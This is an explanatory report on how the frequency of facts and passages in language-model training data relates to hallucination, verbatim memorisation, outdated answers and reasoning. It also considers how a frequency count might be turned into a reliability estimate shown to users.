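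Counts from a substitute corpus may still be useful. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five corpora and found that the questions ranked very similarly by document count across the corpora, with Spearman correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. However, trivia questions provide little evidence about specialist subjects, and the agreement may be weaker for a corpus with a lot of licensed or synthetic text. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of errors in the counts.

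Researchers can also use proxies to test skills that are not about facts. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) adapts a grammar test in which a model is given two versions of a sentence and should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. It replaces the nouns, verbs and other content words with rarer ones. The frequencies are estimates for the language in general, not counts from each model's training data. Even so, the models consistently gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

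The researchers chose those sentence types because accuracy declined on them, so the figures exaggerate the average effect. The frequencies were estimates for the language in general, not counts from each model's training data. The researchers also warn that a sentence with unusual words may simply be odd or ambiguous. Still, the result suggests that rare words can lower a model's accuracy even when it has seen the grammatical rule many times.

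### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

These curves come from experiments, but there is also a mathematical argument that a model trained on many rare facts will make up facts. The argument starts with a method Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how much a sample has missed.

Imagine a corpus of 20 posts, each of which states what somebody had for lunch. Some lunches were popular topics and others were mentioned by only one person:

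| Lunch | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 2 |
| E, F, G and H | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next post describes a lunch missing from the corpus is

number of facts seen exactly once / number of observations = 4 / 20 = 20%.

To see why this works, we can remove each post from the corpus in turn and check whether any other post mentions the same lunch. For lunches A to D, another post always does. For E to H, none does, so 4 of the 20 posts would have mentioned a new lunch. If the next post comes from the same source, it should mention a new lunch about as often.

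The denominator is the number of posts, not the number of different lunches. Half of the eight lunches appear only once, but the estimate is 20% because people mention the other four so often.

### A lower bound on hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2023) used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to show that a model can predict text very well and still produce many falsehoods. Their argument depends on calibration, which here means that the model's probabilities for groups of statements match how often those statements occur in natural text.

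In the example, about 20% of new posts would describe lunches that aren't in the training data. A calibrated model should therefore assign about 20% of its probability to such lunches. The training data doesn't show which of them really happened, and far more of them are imaginary than real. A post the model generates about one of them is almost certainly false, so about 20% of the model's posts should be false.

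The full result allows for a model that is not perfectly calibrated and for chance in the training sample. In its simplest form, it holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents. Suppose n is a million, 20% of the documents contain facts seen only once, the miscalibration is 5%, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 14%.

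The third term is larger when there are fewer possible wrong answers. A person's birthday has only 364, ignoring leap years, so the term would be 300/364, or about 0.82. The bound would then be below zero and therefore uninformative. The later bound by Kalai and colleagues is derived differently and does apply to birthdays.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, list four assumptions behind the original bound:

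1. Each document states one fact.
2. The training data contains only true statements.
3. There are vastly more false statements than true ones.
4. After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

*Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, describes the fourth assumption as meaning that the model has no reliable signal for telling unseen facts from falsehoods. The assumption is plausible for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but false for arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules and work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison. Kalai and Vempala therefore apply the bound only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training data.

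The bound uses once-seen facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the corpus altogether. It does not imply that models get facts wrong when they have seen them once. It also does not predict how accuracy should change as the number of relevant documents rises from 10 to 10,000, and it cannot explain BLOOM's errors on questions with hundreds of relevant documents. Kalai and Vempala similarly see no statistical reason for models to invent titles of books and articles, since real titles usually appear several times on the web. They suggest that limited capacity might be one cause of invented titles.

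The bound covers text that a model generates without a prompt, but chatbot users always give one. It is weaker for a badly calibrated model, and post-training can reduce calibration. In the example above, the bound would disappear if miscalibration rose to 20%. Kalai and Vempala therefore do not regard hallucination as inevitable. A developer could make a model avoid unfamiliar facts, but its probabilities would then no longer match how often such facts occur in ordinary text.

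### Tests of the theory

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between frequency and accuracy by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once. They began with records from IMDb, a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Such a model can combine parts of two true records into a false one, for example by naming the right director but the year of a different film.

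As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. But Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they do not recommend using the formula to calculate a hallucination rate. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once.

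In a further experiment, they repeated a small part of the training data, as little as 5% of the examples, to make a model overconfident about the facts in it. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested. The model became more likely to state the repeated facts and less likely to make something up, though it had gained no new facts. This is another reason for a frequency display to use exposure instead of the corpus count.

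Uzunoglu and colleagues question the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, because in science, known results make some new ideas much more plausible than others. They divide unseen statements into a small group of plausible candidates and a much larger group of arbitrary ones. If half of the candidates are true, a model that proposes them should make about one discovery for every hallucination, or one for every nine if only 10% are true.

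This was tested by training models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA sequences with particular effects. The right answers came from research published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with a larger share of facts that appear only once made more discoveries, in both fields and across two model families. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

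These models were used to find new answers, which is different from recalling a fact about an obscure person. But the experiments show that accuracy at low counts can vary by subject. A model can only guess a person's birthday if it wasn't in the training data, but it may be able to work out a missing chemical formula from similar ones.

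## How often a text must repeat before a model can recite it

A model can recite a passage without being able to use the facts in it, and vice versa. For example, a model may be able to continue a common software licence word for word because thousands of files contain identical copies. It may also have learned that antibiotics cure most cases of Lyme disease from hundreds of pages that each say so in different words, without being able to recite any of them. A simple count treats both cases the same way, so a frequency display needs to distinguish repeated text from varied text.

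### Testing for recitation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines "extractable" text, and much later work uses its definition. A piece of training text is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given the k tokens that come before it in the training data, choosing the most likely token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

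*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation as the common choice. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens for each, but questions whether a test so strict that one wrong comma fails it is a robust definition. Carlini and colleagues found passages that their largest model failed to recite even though they occurred thousands of times in the training data, often because the model got unimportant characters wrong.

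The test can also count text as memorised when the model did not memorise it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out that a model might add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before.

### Repetitions, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues tested four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages, so they used a suffix array to find passages with up to about 900 copies. They drew 1,000 passages from each of many narrow ranges of repetition, at lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, or about 500,000 passages in total. They then gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

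Each tenfold increase in the number of copies raised the share of passages that the models recited by about the same number of percentage points. The models rarely recited passages with few copies. With 150 tokens of context, the model with 2.7 billion parameters recited 53.6% of passages that occurred 100 times.

Recitation also increased with the logarithm of model size and of prompt length. A model with ten times as many parameters recited about 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model recited 33% when the prompt had 50 tokens and 65% when it had 450. A user who types a short question will therefore see the model recite much less than it can.

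To check that the models were not just good at predicting text, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the Pile. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were predictable, such as sequences of numbers.

These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text. Using a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model could recite at least 1% of the Pile, not counting text that GPT-2 could also recite.

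Repetition had a less regular effect on T5, which learns by filling in missing words. It was better at restoring passages that occurred 138 to 158 times than passages that occurred 159 to 196 times. Most passages in the first group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict. The OPT models showed the same trends as the four original models but recited far less. Even the 66-billion-parameter version recited less of the Pile than the smallest of the original four. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different corpus, and the researchers could not tell how much each mattered.

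### Removing duplicates

Carlini and colleagues also compared 1.5-billion-parameter models that an earlier team had trained on C4 with and without duplicates. For one model, that team had deleted every run of 50 tokens that occurred more than once in the corpus. That model recited 1.2% of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original.

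Removing duplicates did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the process missed some copies, since any method fast enough for a large corpus is imperfect.

Deleting exact duplicates leaves copies with small differences. Fuzzy deduplication removes these near-duplicates too, and *FOLD* (2026) describes it as the dominant technique for cleaning text corpora. But fuzzy deduplication usually compares whole documents, so two different documents can still share a long passage.

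### Copies with small differences

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they collected from the Pile also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens replaced. For 10% of passages, there were as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Near-duplicates may therefore explain some of the recitation that Carlini and colleagues attributed to exact copies.

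The same researchers measured how much a near-duplicate contributes in *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026). They generated passages of 100 tokens, altered them in various ways, and continued training four small models on text that included the originals and the altered versions. They used membership inference to measure how strong a trace each original left, and calculated how many exact copies would have left the same trace. If ten altered versions had the same effect as six exact copies, each altered version would count as 0.6 of an exact copy.

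These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Altered version | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A paraphrase contributed less to memorisation than a version with 15 random tokens, even though the random tokens damaged the meaning. The paraphrases that kept the most wording contributed the most. This suggests that memorisation depends mainly on shared wording, although Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

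They also searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed very similar documents. More than 700,000 passages still occurred at least 1,000 times. They took 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for near-duplicates, and scaled up the results. On average, each passage had about 4,000 near-duplicates that each counted as at least 0.6 of an exact copy. If these contributions simply add up, each passage has the effect of at least 1,000 + 4,000 × 0.6 = 3,400 exact copies.

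Templates are one source of near-duplicates. For example, many Wikipedia articles about French communes differ mainly in the name and a few details.

### Inserting texts a known number of times

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition one of the clearest predictors of memorisation. But in an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model recites a passage because it occurred often or because it is easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting each text into a web corpus a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). The texts included book passages, fictional biographies and test questions. They used an infini-gram index to find and remove existing copies of the longer texts, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

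The table shows how well a simple membership inference test could tell inserted texts from texts the researchers left out. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the models in the table trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies inserted | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
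| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy left almost no detectable trace. The larger model needed only 16 copies of a book passage to reach the score that the smaller one reached with 64. A text can leave a trace in a model that still can't recite it. For Wikipedia passages, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave noticeably higher probabilities to texts with 4 copies, but its ability to recite them began to show only at 16.

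The number of copies a model needs before it can recite a text depends partly on the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the corpus matters, not just the number of copies. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is 160 per trillion, which would be 2,400 copies in a corpus of 15 trillion. This is a rough guide to larger models, since the researchers tested only two corpus sizes and larger models memorise text after fewer copies.

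Memorisation also depends on when in training a text appears. The final 1B model had not memorised texts that the researchers inserted only during the first quarter of training. When they inserted the same texts only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread them throughout training. A model can therefore memorise two equally frequent passages to very different degrees, and a frequency display could not show this without a record of when each passage appeared in training.

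### How much a model can store

A model cannot memorise all of its training data because its weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Morris and colleagues estimated this limit by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no facts or grammar, so a model can predict one only by memorising it.

One way to measure how much of a string a model has memorised is to count the bits the model would save in compressing it. Storing a token that has probability P takes −log₂ P bits. Suppose a string has 50 tokens, each chosen at random from 1,024 possibilities. Without the model, storing the string takes 10 bits per token, or 500 bits in total. If the trained model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, the string takes 1 bit per token, or 50 bits in total. The model has therefore memorised 450 bits about the string.

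As the researchers added more strings, the total amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. They took this maximum as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in models trained on random labels.

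At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per training token, or 0.1 bits for a 50-token passage. This calculation extrapolates from models with at most a few million parameters to one more than a thousand times larger. Even so, the model could not memorise most of its training text word for word.

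With real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual texts until they reached capacity. As the researchers added more data, the models memorised less about each text and relied more on patterns that many texts share.

### Varied wording and usable knowledge

A model that has memorised a fact in one form may not be able to use it in another. In an early example, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) trained RoBERTa to complete statements of facts, then tested it with different wording. With two of the new wordings, the model recalled the facts in only 35% and 20% of cases.

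Wei and colleagues found a similar gap with their fictional biographies. Each biography gave details such as the person's birthplace, university and email address, followed by a long identification number. The models could often produce the number when given the rest of the biography, but not when given only the name. Most users would ask about a person by name, so they might not benefit from a text the model could recite.

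The researchers then trained models on paraphrases instead of identical copies. They had GPT-4.1 mini write a different version of the biography to replace each copy, and checked that every version included all the details. In one test, the model had to choose a missing detail when given all the others. For heavily repeated biographies, the 8B model trained on exact copies was right every time, while the one trained on paraphrases was right 89% of the time. But varied wording made the facts easier to recall from a new question. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high repetition counts.

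This advantage did not appear in every test. The 1B model trained on paraphrases could not generate the details from a name. After training on paraphrased MMLU questions, both models still scored no better than guessing on the original questions. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, however, paraphrases of MMLU questions did improve accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens were close to guessing on MMLU in general.

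### One page copied or many pages written

Suppose 1,000 websites publish identical copies of a press release announcing a museum's opening. Another museum appears on 1,000 pages written by different people, including reviews, news reports and local histories. Each page mentions its museum once.

| | One page copied 1,000 times | 1,000 different pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentions** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
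| **Documents** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Different texts** | 1 | 1,000 |
| **Chance that the model can recite a page** | Higher | Lower |
| **Questions the training text could answer** | Only those covered by the press release | A much wider range |

If the press release does not name the architect, the training data contains nothing about who designed the first museum, no matter how many copies of the release it includes. A "well covered" label would be reasonable for the second museum but misleading for the first. No experiment described here tested this exact contrast. The Hubble paraphrases come closest, but they all contained the same facts, whereas pages by different people would also add new facts.

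Zhang and colleagues found that answers whose wording was very common in the training corpus were often wrong. They attribute these errors to memorised or templated patterns. This is another reason not to treat repeated wording as a sign of reliability.

A display could find the documents that mention a subject, group the near-duplicates, and count the groups. Grouping only those documents would take much less computation than comparing every document in the corpus. It would also avoid grouping the Wikipedia article about one French commune with articles about other communes. The display should also show the total. For the first museum, it could show "1,000 mentions, all from copies of one text".

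## When frequent topics get wrong answers and rare ones get right answers

Models are more accurate on average about subjects that appear more often in their training data, but this doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is right. A model can get a subject wrong even if thousands of independently written pages cover it, for example because the pages themselves are wrong or out of date. It can also answer correctly about a subject that barely appears in its training data, by reasoning or searching the web. How much these exceptions matter for a frequency display depends on whether a better count could detect them.

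### Common falsehoods

Many web pages claim that vaccines cause autism, and many others explain that they do not. Both kinds of page add to the topic's count. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) counted the two kinds separately for 12 disputed medical claims in Dolma, C4 and RedPajama.

For each claim, they chose two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and collected up to 100 documents in which the keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o labelled each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The support ratio is the share of supporting documents among those that took a side. The researchers also scaled up their sample to estimate the number of supporting documents in the whole corpus. These are some of the results for Dolma:

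| Keywords | Support ratio | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% | 330 |

The last two claims have the same number of supporting documents but very different ratios. When the researchers asked whether there was any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, every general-purpose model they tested denied it. But none of the three models with public training data denied that magnet therapy works for arthritis, or that fluoride in drinking water raises the risk of cancer.

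Across the 12 claims, the models' tendency to endorse a claim had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. Both correlations are weak and fall short of the roughly 0.59 needed for statistical significance with 12 claims, so they are only slight evidence that the ratio is the better measure.

The wording of the question also mattered. The general-purpose models supported the false claim in 10% of responses when asked "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?" and in 31% when asked "How does X cause Y?" A topic count would be the same for both questions.

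Showing the support ratio instead of the count would help with the microchips claim. But the ratio measures agreement among documents, and if the display presented agreement as a sign of reliability, the fluoride claim would look well founded.

### Familiar associations

Frequency can also cause errors directly, because training can favour a common continuation over a rare true one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus with 1,000 times as many statements that Brand A's shoes are red as statements that Brand B's are blue. A model trained on it may answer "red" for both brands.

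Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this idea into a formula. They describe a prompt as containing keys, which are noticeable features such as a phrase, and each key as pointing to a task, which is a way of working out the answer. The corpus gives every pair of key and task a prior, which is its weight before the model takes account of the particular prompt:

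prior of a key and task = (key's share of all key occurrences) × (share of that key's occurrences that go with the task).

In one example from Hu and colleagues, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many models recommend walking. Hu and colleagues did not count anything in a corpus, so the numbers below are invented.

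| Key | Occurrences | Task | Occurrences with this task | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short distance | 9,000 | Choose transport by distance | 6,000 | 0.9 × 6,000/9,000 = 0.60 |
| A car wash | 1,000 | Get the car to where it is needed | 500 | 0.1 × 500/1,000 = 0.05 |

The first prior is 12 times the second, so if the model is equally confident in each task's answer, it should recommend walking about 92% of the time.

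This result depends on the strong assumption that nothing in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two keys. A prompt about washing a car might well shift the weight towards the car wash. Hu and colleagues expect the assumption to fail when the two keys often appeared together in training, because the model can then learn which one matters. More training text on the right combination should therefore prevent this error, even though more text on short distances makes it worse.

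To test the idea, they wrote 500 everyday questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong action. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed to mislead, so these rates don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use. The results fit the theory but don't confirm it, because nobody measured how often the associations occurred in the models' training data.

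Jia and colleagues did have counts for a related problem, understanding abbreviations in hospital notes. They estimated that about 168,000 documents use "OP" to mean "operative", yet a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters was right only 28% of the time when "OP" had that meaning. The same model was right 76% of the time about "CVP", a combination of cancer drugs, even though they estimated that only 381 documents use the abbreviation that way. "OP" has many other meanings, which probably made it harder for the model to choose the medical one.

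Even so, Jia and colleagues found that frequency predicted accuracy fairly well across all the abbreviations. The correlations were between 0.44 and 0.66 when they counted every document that contained both an abbreviation and its full form. The correlations rose to between 0.56 and 0.72 when they used GPT-4o to check samples of the documents and adjusted the counts for irrelevant meanings. A more careful count can therefore remove some of the exceptions, although "OP" was still an exception after the adjustment.

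### Familiar facts in unfamiliar combinations

A model may state two facts correctly when asked about each and still fail to combine them. Hu and colleagues tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question contains a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it states that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which makes Witten the answer. The researchers asked in separate conversations whether each man had received the prize.

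The error rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got 23.9% wrong. In 61% of those cases, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Seeing high counts for Einstein, Witten and the Nobel Prize would not have alerted a user to these errors.

Fame didn't explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. Models also made fewer errors when at least one of the two was among the most famous 1% of scientists. Familiarity still helped on average, which gives some support to a frequency display. Hu and colleagues suspect that models are misled by associations between a person and a particular award, employer or field. Counting such pairs, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia,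 would measure this suspected cause more directly than counting names.

A pair count is the same whichever of the two items a question asks for, but a model's accuracy can differ. Suppose the training data contains the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A user can ask where Oasis played its first gig, or which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked 13 models both kinds of question about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Without a reasoning step, GPT-5 scored 82.9% on questions that followed the order in the source text and 74% on reversed ones. These figures cover only facts that the model could supply when given the original passage leading up to them.

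The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. Counting the documents that mention both names could not predict this difference, but a count that recorded which name came first might.

### Outdated facts and new information

Old text can outnumber new text long after a fact has changed. Suppose a prime minister leaves office after ten years, shortly before a developer collects a corpus. The corpus might contain 50,000 documents that name the old prime minister as holding the office and 500 that name the new one. The topic looks well covered, but 99% of these documents give the outdated answer, and all of them would if the change happened after the developer collected the corpus.

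If the corpus records dates, counting by date would help with the prime minister example, because a display could show that recent pages give a different name. However, a page's download date only shows the latest it could have been written, and the page may have been ten years old by then. Dates also can't reveal changes that came after the corpus was complete, but a display could show the cut-off date next to questions about things that often change, such as prices and office holders.

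A user can get around an outdated corpus by pasting a recent article into the prompt, if the model follows it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, studied how much a statement placed before a question changes the answer. They used questions about 122 relations, such as a country's capital, and statements such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz". Their susceptibility score is

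susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer | statement).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the model's answer. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. The first term is the entropy when the answers to all the statements are pooled, and the second is the average entropy for a single statement. Suppose half of the statements name one city and half name another. If the model always repeats the city in the statement, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so its susceptibility is 1 bit. If the statement doesn't affect its answers, its susceptibility is 0.

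Du and colleagues counted how often each subject appeared within 50 words of its correct answer in the Pile. For Pythia-6.9b, the Spearman correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, so facts whose subject and answer appeared together more often were somewhat harder to override. Susceptibility varied widely among rare pairs but was seldom high among very common ones.

This resistance to the prompt is useful when the prompt is wrong, but it might also make a model keep naming the old prime minister after the user has pasted an article about the new one. A "well covered" label could then persuade the user to believe the wrong answer. Those who favour frequency measures could use the same finding to improve the display. When a user supplies a document about a very common subject, the display could include a reminder to check the answer against it.

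A correlation of −0.23 is a weak basis for such advice. Du and colleagues also used 600 statements for each relation, and only six mentioned any given subject, so much of the score may reflect the influence of statements about other subjects. More recent models seem to use supplied text well when it agrees with what they have learned. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong. But the profiles didn't contradict the training data, so this result doesn't show how the models would handle news that contradicts it.

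### How far reasoning narrows the gap

Many recent models generate intermediate text, often called thinking, before they answer. Calderon and colleagues tested whether this helps with rare facts. They classed a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it on Wikipedia, without thinking. They classed it as recalled if the model could also usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with the facts grouped by the page views of the articles they came from:

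| | Least viewed 20% | Most viewed 20% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | about 83% | about 96% | 12.5 |

On this evidence, the model had stored nearly all of the rare facts but often failed to produce them when asked. Thinking reduced the failure rate from about 37% to 17% for rare facts and from about 15% to 4% for popular ones. This narrowed the gap between them by about two-fifths, but the model went from being about 2.4 times as likely to fail on rare facts as on popular ones to about four times as likely. With thinking, users would need a frequency warning less often, but it would still separate safer questions from riskier ones.

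In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues also note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Models may not encode a minor local court case at all, and a low count would then be a better warning than these results suggest.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) likewise found that reasoning improved factual recall in every model and dataset it tested, and that less capable models gained the most. It measured the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct, so the gain may be smaller for a user who sees only one answer.

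Prompting a model to reason step by step may not have the same effect. In *PretrainRL*, Liu and colleagues tried this with base models on PopQA, the question set that includes many obscure subjects. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 10.9% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and from 16.3% to 15.5% for one with 8 billion, but rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, for Llama 3 8B.

### Extra training and web search

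Further training can teach a model about subjects that were rare in its original corpus. "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") appears 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma use it that way. On their test of 100 such terms, Llama 2 13B scored 61%, while MeLLaMA 13B, the same model trained further on medical papers and hospital notes, scored 84%. The test terms came from the same collection of notes that MeLLaMA's developers used, so the gain may be smaller for notes from other hospitals. OpenBioLLM 8B, a Llama 3 model trained further on undisclosed medical data, scored no higher than the original.

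Liu and colleagues raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on PopQA from 16.3% to 38.5% by continuing its training on correct facts. Accuracy reached 48.6% when they also trained the model to assign lower probabilities to its most common wrong answers. They report that models that have already been post-trained learn new facts less well, so developers may not get the same gains by adding facts at that stage.

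A developer could keep the display up to date by adding the later training text to the exposure count, but outsiders usually know even less about this text than about the pretraining corpus. The count would still not reflect part of the effect in these experiments, since lowering the probability of wrong answers helped without adding any new facts.

Web search can supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can also fail on rare subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about images using text from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Its accuracy was 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. In a sample of 1,200 failures, the text collection did not contain the subject in 26% of cases, and the system failed to find the relevant text in another 12%.

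*With Argus Eyes* (2026) gives one reason for such failures. Many retrieval systems use embeddings to find text close in meaning to a question, and embeddings tend to work best for entities that were common in the embedding model's training data. Adding retrieval therefore closes the gap between common and obscure subjects only if the system can find pages about the obscure ones. Searching the whole web would cover more subjects than searching Wikipedia, but an obscure person is likely to have few pages there too, so the training count can still be a useful warning. A display could warn users more directly by showing how many relevant pages the search found.

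### Counting something narrower

People usually respond to these exceptions by suggesting that the display count something more specific than a topic, such as documents that make the particular claim in the answer, recent documents, or documents from trustworthy sources. Each of these would catch some errors but would also have drawbacks.

Counting how often a claim appears requires reading the documents, because a page that contains "vaccines" and "autism" may either assert or deny a link between them. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o label up to 100 documents per claim. One hundred documents of the average length that Liu, Min and colleagues reported for open corpora contain about 86,000 tokens, and an answer may contain ten claims to check. A developer could store the results for common claims, but users most need help with rare ones. With a sample of 100 documents, a support ratio of 31%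 also has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the error is larger when many of the documents take no side.

Counting by source would help most with medical falsehoods. In Dolma, documents supporting the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research. But excluding informal sources would also remove useful text. For example, patient forums supplied 56% of the sampled documents that use "BM" to mean breast milk.

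Such a filter would also change what the count means. The model also trained on the blogs, so counting only research papers would measure how much good evidence exists, not what the model learned. A user who wants to know whether fluoride causes cancer would probably learn more from reading one of those papers than from seeing how many there are.

Narrower counts are also smaller. Suppose a topic has 1,000 documents and a display divides them by position on a claim (for, against or neither), by five time periods and by the nine source types that Jia and colleagues used. Each of the 135 groups would contain about seven documents on average. Many would contain none, and a few labelling errors could reverse the result.

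Counting training texts by claim, date or source would not reveal the car-wash error, because the prompt already contains everything the model needs, and texts about car washes and short distances can all be accurate and recent. Finding such errors requires testing the model's answers.

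## Turning a count into a reliability estimate for one answer

A user who learns that a subject has 5,000 mentions in the training data still has to guess how reliable the answer is. Jadair's density labels add a percentage, but Jadair chose those percentages only as illustrations. A developer can estimate real ones by asking the model many questions with known answers, recording each subject's count and whether the model was right, and fitting a curve that relates accuracy to count.

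The usual choice is a logistic curve:

P(correct) = σ(a + b · log₁₀ count), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast accuracy rises with each tenfold increase in the count. A program finds the values of a and b that make the recorded right and wrong answers as probable as possible. Here are some results with the invented values a = −3 and b = 0.8:

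| Count | a + b · log₁₀ count | Estimated chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | 10% |
| 1,000 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.6 | 93% |

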